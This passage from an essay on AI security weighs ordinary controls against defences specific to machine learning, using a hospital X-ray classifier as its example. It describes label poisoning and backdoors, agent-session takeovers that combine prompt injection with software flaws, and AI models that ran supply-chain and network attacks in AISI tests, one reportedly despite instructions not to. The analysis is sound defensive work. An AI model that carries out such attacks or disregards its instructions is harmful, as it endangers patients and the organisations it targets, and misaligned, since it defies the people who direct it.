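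Counts of threats or flaws are weaker evidence, because they don't show how often attackers use them. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, collected 93 threats: 26 from MITRE's ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They conclude that machine learning needs its own security frameworks. But most of these threats come from research papers, which favour new attacks. In the 854 code repositories they also examined, the most frequent problems were ordinary ones, such as denial of service and programs that don't check their input. A language model did much of the extraction, and the results need checking. For example, the paper wrongly lists GPT-2 as a convolutional network, a type of model used mostly for images.

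Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* classifies 51.4% of publicly recorded AI-related software flaws under GPUs and other hardware, and only 14.4% under model security. These records are meant to track faults that a software maker can fix, so they probably leave out most weaknesses in what a model has learned.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026 and gave support in 337 cases, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026). At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. Presumably few of these intruders were after a model, so the figures describe intrusions in general.

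The NCSC's review also supports the third step. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) reports that even state-linked intruders often used flaws the victim could already have patched. The LiteLLM compromises and the Hugging Face breach likewise depended on credentials that had too many permissions.

### Attacks that nobody detects

All these records contain only attacks that somebody noticed. A stolen database may turn up for sale, but a backdoor in a classifier may never be discovered. Suppose a record lists 98 conventional attacks and two attacks on learning. If defenders detect half of all conventional attacks but only one in a hundred attacks on learning, the true numbers are 196 and 200. A record made up almost entirely of conventional attacks would then be consistent with attacks on learning being slightly more common.

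Apruzzese and colleagues accept this. They write that real attackers may compute gradients after all, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and call for research into how investigators could recognise adversarial examples after an attack.

However, the detection rates in the example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. An attacker who wants money usually has to cause a loss that somebody will eventually notice, but a spy or saboteur who plants a backdoor and waits may go unnoticed for longer.

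A better reply is that prevention doesn't depend on detection. If an intruder needs a stolen key to poison the hospital's labels, a key that expires after an hour may stop the attack even if the data team would never have noticed the poisoning. The objection is therefore strongest for attacks that need no intrusion, and the hospital has a reason to spend something on detecting those. It could keep the X-rays it receives from outside and have a radiologist check a sample of the classifier's answers.

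### Models that outsiders are allowed to use

How many systems are open to attack without an intrusion? Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, between April and July 2023. They asked what outsiders could reach in one of each respondent's projects:

| What outsiders could do | Share of respondents |
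|---|---|
| Query the model and see its answers, but nothing more | 32.8% |
| Nothing at all | 25.1% |
| Send inputs without seeing the answers | 7.4% |
| Obtain the model itself | 7.7% |
| Obtain the training data | 6.6% |

(The last two rows come from separate questions, and about a quarter of respondents left at least one question on access unanswered.)

An outsider would have to break in or deceive an insider before attacking the model in at least a quarter of these projects, but could start straight away in about a third. Many published attacks would still be difficult. Researchers who attack a model without seeing its weights most often need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents allowed a number in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit. Limiting queries is an ordinary security control that would make some of these attacks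 harder.

Grosse and colleagues also found that research on poisoning assumed attackers had too much control, since most of the papers they considered gave them 10% to 30% of the training data. That criticism is less convincing now, because the later study in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor suggests that a tiny share can be enough. In addition, of the respondents who kept outsiders away from their training data, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, where a stranger could have altered it beforehand.

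Most of the survey's respondents worked for European or North American companies. The survey excluded people who only used services such as ChatGPT, and it predates most of today's agents. More recently, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reported that the company's detections of longer malicious instructions rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Check Point sells protection against such attacks, and a detection doesn't mean the attack would have worked.

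Ordinary security can still limit the damage. An agent that can read a calendar but can't send email or open files gives a successful attacker very little. But ordinary security doesn't stop the hostile text, and small software flaws can become serious when combined with it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how US government testers took over an agent's session about half the time by combining an attack on the model with two software flaws that had seemed useless to attackers. A company that runs an agent on strangers' text should therefore pay for both kinds of defence from the start. The hospital classifier takes most of its images from the hospitals' own scanners, so putting ordinary security first suits it better.

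### When a clean copy is enough and when to retrain

Damage from data poisoning can remain after the intruder is gone. The hospital group has to retrain only if a model has learned from the altered data.

It first needs a verified copy, one that matches a hash recorded before the intrusion. It can then work out the repair from what changed and when:

| What the intruder did | When | Repair |
|---|---|---|
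| Copied files but changed nothing | Any time | Replace the credentials; the copies are gone for good |
| Changed the model file, wrapper or settings | After the final test | Restore the verified copy |
| Changed labels | After the last training run | Restore the labels; no model has learned from them |
| Changed labels | During a run | Restore the labels and resume from a checkpoint saved before the change |
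| Changed labels | Before a run | Restore the labels and retrain |
| Replaced the pre-trained model | Before fine-tuning | Download a verified copy and repeat the fine-tuning |

If the intruder changed the labels 61½ hours into the six-day (144-hour) run, the team can resume from the hourly checkpoint saved at hour 61 and repeat 83 hours of training instead of all 144. This assumes that the program fetches labels from the store throughout the run. If it copied them all to the cluster at the start, the change never reached the model and the team only has to repair the store.

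The team may not know when the labels changed. Organisations in IBM's 2026 study took 183 days on average to identify a breach. If the hospital group retrains every month, about six models could have learned from the false labels by then, and a store that keeps old versions for 90 days would no longer hold the correct labels. The group would have to restore a copy that certainly predates the intrusion, or ask radiologists to label the images again.

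Some backdoors survive further training on clean data, so it isn't a reliable fix. A verified copy of the model doesn't help either if it was already poisoned when the team approved it.

Repairing the model doesn't correct the decisions it has already influenced. The hospitals would still have to find every patient whose scan the altered classifier had labelled healthy and have a radiologist review the scan again. IBM's researchers, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), write that attacks on a model's behaviour extend repairs "beyond technical recovery into trust and governance".

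Poisoning does more harm when the damage lasts, but that isn't by itself a reason for specialised defences. If the intruder got in with a stolen key, the added harm is a reason to spend more on protecting keys, keeping old versions and checking hashes. It is a reason to spend more on defences specific to machine learning only where the poisoned data came in without an intrusion.

### Why reviewing data is harder than reviewing code

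Ordinary controls may also work less well on data. A dataset, like a model's weights, is too large to review line by line, so the team has to review samples instead.

Suppose an intruder has relabelled 2,000 X-rays in a collection of 200,000, or one in a hundred. A radiologist would have to check about 300 random images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one false label, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. At two minutes each, that would take ten hours. In the 250-document study, about one in 620,000 of the largest model's training documents was poisoned, assuming all documents were the same length. A reviewer would have to sample about 1.9 million documents for the same 95% chance of including a poisoned one, and would still have to recognise it.

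Sampling can catch crude tampering but not a careful attack. Automatic scanners don't solve this problem, since they miss many malicious model files even though those files contain recognisable code.

Controls on who may change data carry over much better than reviews of its content. A log entry showing that one account changed 2,000 labels on a Sunday night is suspicious whatever the images show. The hospital group could require a second person to approve any change to more than 100 labels, much as a company requires two signatures on a large payment. This wouldn't help against a labeller who enters a few false diagnoses a day as part of her normal work. To detect those, the group would need a second radiologist to label some of the same images independently, which costs far more.

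### Do automated attackers change the order?

AI systems can now carry out attacks themselves, which might change whether ordinary security should come first. They could make existing attacks easier or make new kinds of attack possible.

There is good evidence that AI models make attacks easier. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a supply-chain attack in none of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

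Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a harder test that AISI published in December 2026. The target was a research company's simulated network, with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

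To see how this affects the first step, suppose access to a hospital's network is worth $5,000 to a criminal. If a hired intruder charges $4,000 per attempt, the criminal breaks even only when four attempts in five succeed. If each attempt costs $168, about one success in thirty is enough. Criminals can then profit from attacking organisations that were previously too small or too well protected to be worth the trouble.

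The test also gives some reason to doubt the third step, because the network already had many of the controls that defenders rely on, including a separate workstation for administrators and software that monitors for malicious programs. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), warns against treating the result as proof that AI can break into any hardened organisation. The result still suggests that defenders need people to respond to alerts as well as preventive controls.

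There is much less evidence for new kinds of attack. techUK reports that, up to August 2026, the NCSC had not seen AI make a new class of attack possible in real attacks. In IBM's study, AI played a part in one in four malicious breaches, and nearly half of those involved faked voices or video, a cheaper form of impersonation. The models in AISI's December test devised new techniques, but used them for an ordinary purpose, taking over a network.

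For now, automated attackers make ordinary security more urgent. Haigh advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, disconnect systems that don't need internet access, and rehearse isolating and restoring compromised systems. He acknowledges that this advice isn't new. Automation could also make attacks on learning easier, for example by trying thousands of altered inputs without supervision. Neither AISI test measured that, so the hospital group should reconsider the order of its priorities when somebody does.

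### What the law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act doesn't rank the two kinds of security. Article 15 requires providers to make high-risk systems resilient against outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities. It also requires measures, "where appropriate", against several attacks on learning: poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Grosse and colleagues consider the phrase "where appropriate" crucial because outsiders' access varies so much from one system to another.

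Article 15 doesn't apply yet, because the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, so a diagnostic classifier in an EU hospital would probably have until then. But data-protection law already requires the hospital to secure its patients' X-rays.

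Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. Their providers must adequately protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, and must test the model by attacking it. If the hospital's language model is in this group, these duties belong to the company that provides it, but the hospital still has to protect its own key.

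Guidance from NIST and from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is voluntary for most private companies in the United States. In December 2025 NIST published a draft profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. CISA and its partners published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. Most of its advice is conventional, such as tracking where data came from, checking hashes and signatures, encrypting files and restricting access. It discusses poisoned data as a separate risk, with additional measures such as looking for anomalies before training.
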